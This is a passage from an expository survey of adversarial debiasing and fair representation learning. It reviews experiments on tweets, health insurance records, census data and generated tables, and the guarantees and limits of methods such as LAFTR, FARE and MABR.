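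The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, in which a model had estimated each author's race from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg kept only estimates with more than 80 percent confidence and used African American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. Gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over) came from 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. The researchers balanced the data so that random guessing would score 50 percent on every task and attribute.

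Elazar and Goldberg's encoder reads a tweet word by word and produces Z. One small network predicts the task label from Z, and an adversary of the same design predicts A from Z through a gradient reversal layer. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50 percent and stayed there, and it was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the training data. The fresh probe then reached 56.0 percent, even though the adversary's accuracy looked like complete success. The other tasks gave similar results.

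| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without → with adversary | Gap the fresh probe makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4 → 64.7% | 12 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2 → 81.5% | 26 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5 → 75.6% | 17 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7 → 72.5% | 15 points |

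The last column follows from the probe's accuracy. When two groups are equally large, its accuracy is the average of the share of group 1 it assigns to group 1 and the share of group 0 it assigns to group 0. If a lender accepted everyone the probe assigned to group 1, the two groups' acceptance rates would therefore differ by twice its accuracy minus one. Edwards and Storkey's guarantee would rule out any such gap if an adversary with 50 percent accuracy really were the best of its family. The original task classifier may have a much smaller gap, since it was not trained to predict the author's group.

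Adversarial training cut the probe's advantage over chance on the sentiment task from 14.5 points to 6. For gender and age, it cut the advantage by only about two points out of ten.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

The adversary's accuracy measures only how well one classifier, with one set of weights, predicts A. The propositions of Zhang and colleagues concern an adversary that predicts A as well as possible, which is a much stronger condition.

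Suppose Z holds only two numbers. The first is +1 for authors in group 1 and −1 for authors in group 0, and the second is always 0. The adversary learns to predict the group from the first number and is always right. Gradient reversal then trains the encoder to set the first number to 0 for everyone. Meanwhile, training on the task leads the encoder to put some group-related wording into the second number, which becomes +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. The adversary still gives the second number zero weight, so its accuracy is 50 percent. The gradient it sends back depends on its own weights, so it does not push the encoder to remove the group information from the second number. A fresh probe trained on the frozen Z soon learns to use the second number and is always right.

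In real training, the adversary would eventually learn to use the second number, but by then the encoder would be changing again. The encoder keeps changing to make the adversary fail, whereas the probe can train on a fixed encoder for as long as it needs. This explains how a probe with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, can outperform the adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had only memorised how to hide the author's group in its training tweets and failed on new ones. They trained probes on 90 percent of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10 percent. The probes could still predict the group, so the encoder had not fully hidden it even there. Rare words partly explained this. Tweets that at least nine of ten probes classified correctly contained much rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word that one group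 uses more may receive too few training updates for the adversary to neutralise it. However, when Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a better-protected one, they found that most of the leakage came from the component that combines words into a sentence.

A probe can also be more powerful than the adversary, as the survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) used adversaries to try to remove gender, age and accent from numerical representations of voices. Stronger adversaries reduced leakage but made the system worse at recognising speakers, and nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information at the strongest settings. Theory suggests that a deterministic network, which adds no random noise, will tend to keep some of this information.

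### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg next tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, multiplied its weight λ by up to five, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting points. They hoped that each adversary would capture a different aspect of the language.

Each approach helped on at least one task, but none was best on all of them. On the sentiment task, no larger adversary beat the original one, but using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy from 56.0 to 54.8 percent. Five adversaries also worked best for gender, where the probe's accuracy was 54.1 percent. For age, a single adversary with five times the weight reduced leakage most, lowering the probe's accuracy to 53.2 percent, but it also lowered task accuracy from 74.7 to 69.0 percent. On the sentiment task, either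 that weight or ten adversaries left the classifier guessing at random.

Real data are rarely balanced, so the researchers also built a skewed version of the sentiment task, in which 80 percent of one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80 percent of the other class came from the other group. An ordinary classifier could now use race to predict sentiment, and a probe predicted race from its representation with 73.5 percent accuracy. One standard adversary reduced the probe's accuracy to 60.6 percent. Larger adversaries were less effective, leaving it as high as 69.4 percent. Five adversaries reduced it the most, to 58.6 percent, but lowered task accuracy by five points more than the standard one did.

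Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that developers should check it with a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data.

### Whether the leakage reaches new authors

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) checked the probe's results by repeating the gender and age experiments, then applying the same probes to other Twitter samples, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Some word patterns, such as "as a mother", indicate gender almost anywhere, while others do so only in one sample or by accident.

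After adversarial training, the probe still identified age with 53.5 percent accuracy and gender with 53.7 percent accuracy on held-out tweets from the original collection. On other sources, its accuracy was mostly between 48 and 53 percent, though it reached 55.1 percent for age on blogs. The probe for the ordinary classifier also did worse on other sources. Its accuracy on age fell from 67.9 percent on the original collection to between 50 and 51 percent on every other source. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage consisted of correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people.

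This weakens the gender and age results, which rest on only 436 people. It has less bearing on race, which Barrett and colleagues did not retest. When Elazar and Goldberg applied their race probe to 166,000 unseen tweets from the same corpus, it did slightly better than before, at 59.7 percent. The race labels also partly reflect wording, so the link between the two should be stable. A probe's failure to transfer shows only that the cues it learned do not carry over. A new probe trained on blogs might find other signs of gender in the same representation.

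### Diverse adversaries: smaller gaps, same leakage

Adversaries that start from different random weights may all learn the same thing. To prevent this, *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) adds a penalty that grows when two adversaries' hidden representations of Z overlap. The penalty is zero when the representations are at right angles to each other, so it pushes each adversary to use different evidence of the author's group.

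They tested three such adversaries on sentiment and race, using tweets from the same corpus. They skewed the training data 80 to 20 and left the test data balanced. They froze DeepMoji, an existing emoji-prediction network, and trained only a few layers on top of it. The table gives averages over ten runs. Leakage is the accuracy of a linear probe, for which 50 percent is chance.

| Training | Task accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Leakage from the hidden layer | Leakage from the output |
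|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 48.4 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 28.6 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 31.8 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 24.7 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The diverse adversaries gave the fairest predictions, and their results varied less from run to run. Accuracy also rose, probably because a classifier that has learned to use race as a shortcut makes more mistakes on a balanced test set. On a test set as skewed as the training data, the shortcut would work, and removing it might lower accuracy.

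The hidden layer, however, revealed race almost as clearly as before. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed DeepMoji network and suggest that developers need to train the whole model against the adversary. But the adversaries were three-layer networks, which should be able to find anything a linear probe finds. Either they were far from optimal or the trainable layers did not respond to them enough. The results also show that gaps in error rates can shrink a lot while leakage from Z hardly changes, because the output layer uses only a small part of what Z contains. Smaller gaps may be enough for a classifier with one fixed task, but not for a representation that others will reuse.

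There appear to be few later tests of whether diverse adversaries reduce hidden leakage. The closest evidence comes from chest X-rays rather than text. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), an ensemble of adversaries met the criterion for erasing demographic information in one of three settings.

### Training with few group labels, or borrowed ones

All these experiments assume that developers know the group of every author in the training data. Beutel and colleagues had already found that 500 census records with known sex could be enough. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) applied the same idea to text. The predictor learns from all tweets with a task label and the adversary from those with a group label, and the two sets need not overlap.

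For sentiment classification, race labels for 10 percent of the 100,000 training tweets gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as race labels for all of them. With 1 percent, debiasing still worked, but accuracy was lower for any given fairness gap. For hate speech detection, age labels for even 0.1 percent of the tweets, about 31, came close to the full result. An adversary probably can't learn much about how age shows in language from so few examples, so some of the benefit may come from a general regularizing effect on training.

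Borrowing labels from another dataset worked less well. When the race labels came from a hate-speech collection, the sentiment classifier had a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than with 1 percent of the race labels from its own dataset, though some models still halved the gap with little loss of accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging of reviews, borrowed age labels made little difference. The accuracy gap between older and younger authors was 1.74 points without debiasing and between 1.57 and 1.75 points with it. The test set had only 600 sentences.

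In *Fair classification via domain adaptation*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed FairDA, a method for target datasets that lack group labels. It trains a model to predict the group attribute A on a source dataset that has these labels, while an adversary makes the source and target representations alike so that the model also works on the target. A second adversary then debiases the target classifier using the predicted attribute, Â.

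Liang and colleagues prove that the method can still work when some of the guesses are wrong. Suppose 80 percent of the people the model guesses to be women are women, as are 30 percent of those it guesses to be men. If the second adversary is completely defeated, Z has the same distribution in both guessed groups. Let W and M be the distributions of Z among actual women and men. Then 0.8W + 0.2M = 0.3W + 0.7M, which is possible only if W = M, so Z also has the same distribution among actual women and men. The proof needs the guesses to be better than random. It also assumes that, among actual women, Z is unrelated to whether the model guessed their gender correctly, and likewise for men. That is doubtful for text, because the guess and Z both come from the same words. A woman whose wording leads the model to take her for a man may well have an unusual Z too.

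Liang and colleagues compared FairDA with an ordinary classifier and three methods that need no group labels, in six experiments on criminal records, census data, online comments and photographs. FairDA had the smallest gap in positive predictions in five experiments and the smallest gap in true positive rates in five. In the only text experiment, it learned to predict race from comments written before July 2017 and debiased a classifier of toxic comments written later. The gap in positive predictions fell from 10.8 to 8.5 points, and accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.9 percent. The gap in true positive rates fell from 11.8 to 6.9 points, but the standard deviation over five runs was 4.8 points. In all six experiments, the group labels came from another part of the same dataset, which is an easier test than taking them from a different platform, as Han and colleagues did.

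Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, measured more directly how wrong guesses about the sensitive attribute affect debiasing. They predicted the party of 736 American politicians from their tweets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Their fairness score divides the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, and a common legal rule of thumb sets the minimum at 0.8. Without mitigation, the score was 0.52. Adversarial debiasing raised it to 0.862 using the politicians' true gender, but only to between 0.67 and 0.68 using gender that three existing models had inferred from tweets or images.

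Guessed labels were much better than none, but they lost about half of the improvement and left the classifier below 0.8. The inference models correctly classified 83 to 88 percent of the men but only 57 to 68 percent of the women. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the test set had only about 147 politicians and the unmitigated score appears to come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that an adversary cannot train. Wang and Singh advise using inferred labels only when the inference is at least 75 percent accurate. They list adversarial debiasing among the more sensitive methods, which are better suited to accuracy above 90 percent.

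### MABR: adversaries without group labels

Developers who cannot guess which groups the authors belong to need some other sign of bias. Orgad and Belinkov's *BLIND* (2022) trains a helper model, which is not told the task, to predict whether the main classifier will get an example right. If the helper can predict this, the example probably contains a simple shortcut, and BLIND gives it less weight in training. Orgad and Belinkov had first tried adversarial training and found it "highly unstable and impractical".

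Yin, Wang and Ling combine this idea with adversaries in *MABR* (multilayer adversarial bias removal). They start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which processes text through a stack of layers. Training goes as follows.

1. The main model trains normally for one pass through the data. At every layer, a bias detector reads that layer's representation and learns to predict whether the main model will classify the example correctly.
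2. Examples with a detector score above a threshold count as biased. So do all examples that the main model gets wrong, because detectors tend to find only the easy cases.
3. At every layer, an adversary tries to tell these flagged examples from the rest. Gradient reversal pushes the main model to make them indistinguishable.
4. The detectors keep learning and the flags keep changing. Training stops before accuracy falls below 98 percent of its best value, so the choice of model needs no group labels either.

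Placing detectors at several layers is meant to catch different kinds of bias. Early layers may link single words such as "nurse" to women, while later ones may link leadership to men. The experiments covered classifying the sentiment of 100,000 tweets, with race as the attribute, and predicting occupations from 400,000 online biographies, with gender as the attribute. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over all classes, of the difference in true positive rates between the groups. R-LACE, a concept-erasure method that edits a representation directly, uses group labels.

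| Task and model | Accuracy, ordinary → MABR | Gap, ordinary → MABR | Gap, BLIND | Gap, R-LACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 77.1 → 76.6% | 24.3 → 13.7 points | 20.2 | 14.0 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 77.9 → 76.3% | 26.1 → 12.6 points | 21.3 | 15.7 |
| Occupation, BERT | 86.9 → 85.7% | 13.5 → 10.1 points | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Occupation, RoBERTa | 86.3 → 85.2% | 13.2 → 10.9 points | 12.3 | 12.4 |

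MABR nearly halved the gap on sentiment and reduced it by a sixth to a quarter on occupations, with a small loss of accuracy. Removing multilayer detection raised BERT's gap on occupations from 10.1 to 12.8 points and RoBERTa's gap on sentiment from 12.6 to 16.2 points. It raised BERT's gap on sentiment and RoBERTa's gap on occupations by only about one point.

The reason for these gains is less clear. The detectors on BERT scored above 79 percent before adversarial training and stayed above 76 percent afterwards, which the paper takes as evidence that the model relied on shortcuts. But BERT itself classified about 77 percent of the test tweets correctly. If it did about as well on the tweets the detectors were tested on, a detector that always predicted "correct" would score almost as high. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary adversary trained with group labels, so it cannot show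 how much developers lose by doing without the labels. MABR's adversaries are not trained to predict the author's group, so Z may reveal it as clearly as before, and the paper does not test this by training a fresh probe for race or gender.

### Whether text needs its own design

Most of these additions would work on other kinds of data. Diverse adversaries and separate group labels require only a network that produces an internal representation, FairDA has been applied to tables and photographs, and MABR's detectors could be attached to the layers of any deep network. Two recent methods, however, rely on something specific to language.

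Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Their classifier has an adversary that predicts which group a post targets, such as women or refugees, rather than the author's group. The classifier also has an output that learns to predict the marked words.

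Their fairness measure is also different. The researchers used standard explanation techniques to score how much each word contributed to a classification, then checked how well these scores matched the human markings for each group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.058 for the classifier alone. Training on the marked words reduced it to 0.052, the adversary alone to 0.036, and both together to 0.030. The marked words mainly improved the match, while the adversary did more to narrow the gap between groups. Accuracy rose from 74.8 to 76.3 percent in this comparison. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger gain, but its baseline is a weaker version of the same classifier, at 69.2 percent. The gap in explanation scores does not measure leakage or each group's error rates, so reducing it does not show that the classifier treats the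 groups more equally.

Human markings may help because a hate-speech classifier often needs the word that names the target. An adversary that removes all trace of the target could remove part of the evidence, and training on the markings encourages the model to keep it.

*Task-Adaptive Debiasing with SCM for Sentiment Analysis* (2025) deals with this conflict by varying the adversary's strength from one text to the next. It uses the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent they make a group seem. A lexicon scores each text on both dimensions, and texts with stronger cues receive more debiasing pressure. On product reviews, film phrases and social media posts, this reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy when the cues had no bearing on the sentiment. When the cues were closely tied to the sentiment, debiasing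 tended to harm both accuracy and parity. For example, calling a waiter "friendly" in a review expresses both warmth and a positive opinion.

The same conflict can arise in any kind of data when the sensitive attribute and the label share evidence. In text that evidence is often a single word, which is a good reason to add human markings or a lexicon. These work only where someone has marked the words or built a lexicon for that language. The basic recipe ran on every text task here and usually narrowed the measured gaps, but its settings did not carry over as well. Elazar and Goldberg found that the best adversary changed with the task and the attribute even within Twitter, so a developer who moves to a new text task has to tune the adversary again and train a new probe to check the result.

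## Health insurance records: one representation for tasks not chosen in advance

If an organisation could debias its data once and share only the result, developers would not have to retune an adversary for every new task. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for cases where one company holds the data and others make the predictions. In online advertising, for example, a company sells its records about people to firms that predict what each person will buy.

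The data owner cannot control what the buyers do. An indifferent buyer wants accurate predictions and ignores fairness, while an adversarial buyer wants to discriminate. If the owner sells a representation Z that even an adversarial buyer cannot use to discriminate, an indifferent buyer cannot discriminate by accident either.

### How LAFTR trains the representation

The method, LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations), has the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's system: an encoder, a decoder, a classifier and an adversary that reads Z. The decoder also receives A, so Z does not need to carry it. The combined objective has the same form as theirs:

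L = αL_C + βL_Dec + γL_Adv,

where L_C is the error in predicting Y, L_Dec is the error in rebuilding X, L_Adv is the adversary's score, and α, β and γ are weights that the developer chooses.

The new term, L_Adv, has a different form for each fairness criterion. The adversary predicts a person's group, coded as 0 or 1, by giving a number between 0 and 1. Its error for that person is the distance between this number and the true group.

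- Demographic parity: L_Adv = 1 − (e₀ + e₁), where e₀ and e₁ are the average errors in the two groups. A perfect adversary scores 1, and one that makes the same guess for everyone scores 0.
- Equalized odds: the adversary also receives Y, and L_Adv is 2 minus the sum of four average errors, one for each combination of group and true label.
- Equal opportunity: the score uses only the two errors for people with one of the true labels.

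Edwards and Storkey used cross-entropy averaged over everyone, which can mislead when one group is much larger. In an example from Madras and colleagues, Z is a single bit, 95 percent of people belong to group 0, and Z equals 1 for 40 percent of group 1 but only 3 percent of group 0. An adversary trained with cross-entropy estimates a 40 percent chance of group 1 when Z is 1 and a 3 percent chance when Z is 0. Both are below one half, so it assigns everyone to group 0 and appears to have found no difference between the groups. An adversary trained on L_Adv guesses group 1 whenever Z is 1, which reveals a difference of 37 points. The cross-entropy adversary has learned the same difference, though, and lowering its cut-off from 50 to 5 percent would reveal it.

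### Why the best adversary limits every later classifier

For yes-or-no guesses, the demographic parity score equals the adversary's advantage, which is the share of group 1 it assigns to group 1 minus the share of group 0 it assigns to group 1.

Suppose a lender builds a classifier on Z that accepts 70 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0. An adversary could copy this classifier and guess "group 1" for everyone it accepts, which would give it an advantage of 20 points. If the lender favoured group 0, the adversary would reverse the guesses. For every classifier built on Z, there is therefore an adversary whose advantage equals the classifier's demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary does at least as well as any of these copies, so no classifier's gap can exceed the best adversary's advantage. Edwards and Storkey relied on this limit. The argument does not depend on Y,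 so it covers tasks that nobody had in mind when they trained the encoder.

Consider an invented representation with only three values.

| Value of Z | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 35% |
| High | 20% | 35% |

The best adversary guesses group 1 when Z is medium or high, and its advantage is 70 − 50 = 20 points. There are eight ways to choose which values to accept, and their gaps are 0, 5, 15 or 20 points. Suppose training stops at a weaker adversary that guesses group 1 only when Z is high. Its advantage is 35 − 20 = 15 points. A data owner who took 15 points as the largest possible gap would be wrong, because a lender who accepts people with medium and high values has a gap of 20 points.

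A trained adversary's advantage is therefore only a lower bound on the largest possible gap. Only the best possible adversary gives an upper bound, and gradient descent may not find it. With the tweets, for example, a newly trained probe recovered race after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance.

By the same argument, the best adversary that sees only Ŷ has an advantage equal to that one classifier's gap, so training against it does not limit the gap of any other classifier.

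For equalized odds, the same reasoning applies separately to each group of people with the same true label. The best adversary's score then sets an upper limit on the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, but only for the label the adversary received during training.

### Ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues used the Heritage Health dataset, which contains insurance claims and physicians' records for more than 60,000 patients, to test whether a representation could be reused for new tasks. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70.

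They trained the encoder with a decoder and an equalized odds adversary but no classifier (α = 0), which worked better in practice. The Charlson index therefore affected training only through the adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained ten small networks on Z with no fairness term, one for each of the ten most common condition groups. Each network predicted whether a patient had filed a claim in its group that year. The groups' base rates ranged from 9 to 60 percent.

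They compared LAFTR with a network trained directly on the data for each condition, and with representations taken from three networks trained to predict the Charlson index: an ordinary network, one with a fairness penalty, and one with an adversary that saw only Ŷ and Y, as in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method. The table gives the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between older and younger patients, which can range from 0 to 2.

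| Condition group | Direct from data | Ordinary network | Fairness penalty | Adversary on output | LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 (metabolic) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| NEUMENT (neurological) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| ARTHSPIN (joints and spine) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| SKNAUT (skin and autoimmune) | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| INFEC4 (infections) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
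| Average of all ten | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

LAFTR had the smallest sum on seven of the ten conditions, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than the other models'. Its average sum was about 40 percent below that of the direct networks, although the paper's text reports an improvement of about 20 percent. The fairness penalty and the output adversary gave almost no benefit on the new tasks. Their averages were close to the ordinary network's, which suggests that making one prediction fair does not make the layers beneath it fair.

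LAFTR's representation was still far from safe for every use. The error-rate gaps for metabolic conditions summed to 0.44, which could mean a gap of 22 percentage points in each error rate. The equalized odds bound does not apply here because the adversary received the Charlson index, not the claims for metabolic conditions. A probe predicted age group correctly 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for the ordinary network's representation and about 74 percent for always guessing the larger group. All ten tasks used patients from the same dataset, so the experiment did not test the representation on a new population.

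### Replacing the estimate with a guarantee

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) explains why a data owner cannot always calculate the best adversary's advantage directly. The calculation requires the probability of every value of Z in each group, and a neural encoder can give almost every person a different value. *FARE* instead uses a decision tree as its encoder, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same Z. The best adversary then guesses the group that is over-represented in each cell, as in the three-value example. Counting the people in each cell and adding a margin for sampling error gives a certificate, an upper limit on the gap of any later classifier that holds with 95 percent confidence.

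On the Heritage data, one classifier built on such a representation had an accuracy of 79.3 percent and a gap of 26.2 points between age groups. The certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below that bound.

The certificates were much looser when the researchers predicted five condition groups not used in training. For representations that kept the measured gap within 20 points, the certificates ranged from 48 to 73 points. Keeping the gap within 5 points lowered them to between 12 and 57 points and reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 4.9 points.

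Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, kept the neural encoder and changed how developers check it. The data owner chooses the largest acceptable gap and a confidence level, and sets aside a tenth of the training data. After training the encoder on the rest, the owner trains a separate adversary on the finished representation, measures the adversary's advantage on the reserved data, and calculates an upper confidence limit. If the limit is too high, the method returns no representation. It does not try another candidate on the same reserved data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

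The researchers trained this method and six others, including LAFTR, 20 times on different samples. LAFTR often broke the chosen limit on test data even when it had met the limit on validation data. On the Heritage records, with gender as the sensitive attribute, this happened more often when the researchers reused the representation to predict age instead of the Charlson index. The new method kept within the limit in at least 90 percent of runs, as guaranteed, and returned a representation in at least 90 percent. The guarantee assumes that the separate adversary is close to the best possible and that future people come from the same population as the training data.

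### Limiting how much each record may change

LAFTR preserves information for later tasks by giving the reconstruction error a weight. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations Using Adversarial Models*, set a firm limit instead. Their encoder turns each record into an altered record of the same kind, so that a photograph remains a photograph. The problem is to find

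max over encoders of min over adversaries E[ℓ(h(Z), A)], subject to E[d(Z, X)] ≤ D,

where h(Z) is the adversary's guess, ℓ is its loss and d measures how far the altered record is from the original. During training, a penalty proportional to the square of any excess over D enforces the limit. With a very large D, the encoder can output pure noise, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly and is useless. A small D preserves more of the record and leaves more information about the group. For unknown tasks, they guarantee only demographic parity.

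They first tested the approach on artificial data for which they could calculate the best adversary. Each record had 32 normally distributed measurements, and the groups differed only in their averages. The best encoder of the type they studied adds the most noise to the measurements on which the groups differ most, and none to those that already vary widely within each group. The best adversary's accuracy against the trained encoder was within about 0.7 points of the theoretical optimum. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the formal guarantee holds only for data of this form.

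On the Adult census data, the adversary's accuracy in guessing gender fell from 85 to 67 percent, close to the 66 percent it would get by always guessing male. A classifier trained afterwards still predicted income with at least 81 percent accuracy, compared with 84.5 percent on the original data. The gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 20 points to 6. The representation Z can still differ between groups even when an adversary does little better than always guessing the larger group. Closing the gap almost completely lowered income accuracy to about 79 percent, only three points above predicting a low income for everyone. At a gap of 6 points, LAFTR was 2.5 points more accurate, but it had been trained with income as its task.

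The clearest test of reuse involved more than 20,000 photographs of faces. The encoder altered the images to hide gender, and separate models then predicted ethnicity and age from them. Accuracy in guessing gender fell from 94 to about 62 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for always answering "male". Ethnicity accuracy fell by about 14 percent, to 74 percent, and the largest gap between men and women in the predicted share of any ethnicity fell from 14 to 3 points. The average error in predicting age rose from 7.2 to 8.7 years. At stronger settings, the encoder redrew some faces as the opposite gender.

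On motion-sensor data from 30 people, the same approach reduced accuracy in identifying the person to 3.8 percent, close to chance, while accuracy in recognising activities such as walking or sitting fell by at most 18 percent. These results are stronger evidence for reusing a representation than LAFTR's results on a single dataset, but only on held-out data of the same kind.

### What no representation can guarantee

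Buyers may use a representation on people quite unlike those in the owner's data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues studied what an owner can promise in that case in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021). They treat a representation as a fixed rule that converts each person's record into Z, and a task as a population and a true label for each person in it. They mainly ask whether every possible classifier built on Z is fair, which is the protection needed against an adversarial buyer.

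If the population can change freely, a representation cannot guarantee demographic parity unless it prevents classifiers from distinguishing between people at all. Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others will accept some members of one group and reject some members of the other. In a population made up only of those accepted members and those rejected members, the gap in acceptance rates is 100 percentage points.

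Less extreme changes can also widen the gap between groups. In the three-value example, no classifier had a gap above 20 points. Suppose a bank branch attracts different applicants, so that 10 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1 now have a high Z. A lender who accepts only high values then has a gap of 50 points, even though the representation is unchanged.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the owner's data had the groups in a one-to-two ratio. That difference alone would not break demographic parity, which compares rates within each group, not the number of applicants. The guarantee fails when the mix of people within a group changes.

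Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even when the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues prove that one representation cannot make every classifier satisfy equalized odds on two tasks while allowing perfect prediction on both. The proof assumes the groups' base rates differ on at least one task.

Suppose the tasks are predicting diabetes and predicting arthritis. Since Z allows perfect prediction, a buyer can build a classifier that accepts exactly the people with diabetes and use it to predict arthritis. Equalized odds then requires the share of people with diabetes to be the same in both groups, both among people with arthritis and among people without it. Swapping the two conditions gives two more requirements. Together, the four requirements determine the proportions of people with both conditions, only diabetes, only arthritis, and neither, so these proportions must be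 the same in both groups. The base rates must then be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. The one exception is when the second label is the reverse of the first, such as repayment and default.

This result applies only when a representation must allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and protect against every possible classifier. It does not rule out a representation that is moderately accurate and moderately fair on several tasks, which is what LAFTR produced. Lechner and colleagues leave open how large that trade-off is. An indifferent buyer is also less of a threat than an adversarial one, since a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies equalized odds.

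The data owner can still achieve demographic parity if they know the population and it does not change. New labels for the same people do not affect this, because the bound does not depend on the label. The owner can also achieve equalized odds for one known task if they can use its labels in training.

The protection can also fail if a buyer adds other data. Lechner and colleagues construct two yes-or-no features that each reveal nothing about a person's group on their own. The two features always match in one group and always differ in the other, so a classifier that sees both can separate the groups perfectly. Even if the owner has shown that Z is safe by itself, it may not be safe when combined with another column.

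### Removing several biases from a generated table

A data owner could also publish artificial records instead of a representation of real ones. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* describes a method for language models that write table rows as text, with entries such as "age is 20". The developer sorts the columns into sensitive attributes, outcomes such as income and education, and everything else. Let A stand for all the sensitive columns together and O for all the outcomes. Training minimises

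I(A; O) + β D(p‖q),

where I(A; O) is the mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when A and O are independent. D(p‖q) measures how far the new generator q has moved from the original p, and β sets the balance between the two aims. If the mutual information reaches zero, every outcome in the generated table is independent of every combination of sensitive attributes.

This method needs no adversary because a language model writes a row one column at a time and assigns a probability to each possible entry. The developer can therefore calculate how much knowing someone's race and gender changes the probability of their income and education. One version, UDF-DPO, fine-tunes the model to favor rows in which this change is small. The other, UDF-MIX, leaves the model unchanged and draws income and education from a mixture of the model's usual distribution and one that ignores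 race and gender. A small network sets the proportions of the mixture for each group.

The researchers generated artificial versions of the Adult dataset, trained classifiers on them and measured demographic parity gaps. They compared their method with others, including DECAF-DP and TabFairGAN, which they had trained to remove only the link between gender and income.

| Source of training data | Income accuracy | Gap by gender | Education accuracy | Gap by race |
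|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 84.1% | 19.8 points | 69.8% | 7.3 points |
| Ordinary language model | 84.3% | 17.3 | 67.6% | 7.1 |
| DECAF-DP | 76.0% | 1.1 | 57.5% | 9.3 |
| TabFairGAN | 80.6% | 4.2 | 68.4% | 8.1 |
| UDF-DPO, β = 0.1 | 76.4% | 1.4 | 66.3% | 2.0 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 0.1 | 82.1% | 6.0 | 66.3% | 3.4 |

The methods that targeted gender and income left the gap by race slightly larger than in the real data, while the two new versions reduced both gaps. UDF-DPO's income accuracy is barely above the 76 percent from predicting a low income for everyone, so UDF-MIX is the better compromise on that task. The gap by race does not change predictably with UDF-MIX's β. It was 3.4, 8.0 and 3.5 points at β = 0.1, 1 and 10.

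The advantage was smaller on a dataset of students' grades, where the two outcomes were grades from successive periods. Although DECAF-DP was trained only on the first-period grade, its gap on the second was 5.8 points, almost the same as UDF-MIX's 5.7. But its accuracy on the second grade was much lower, at 72 percent against 89.

A gap can remain even if the mutual information is zero. The outcome columns in the generated table are then independent of sex, but other columns may still differ between men and women, and a classifier that uses them can make different predictions for the two groups.

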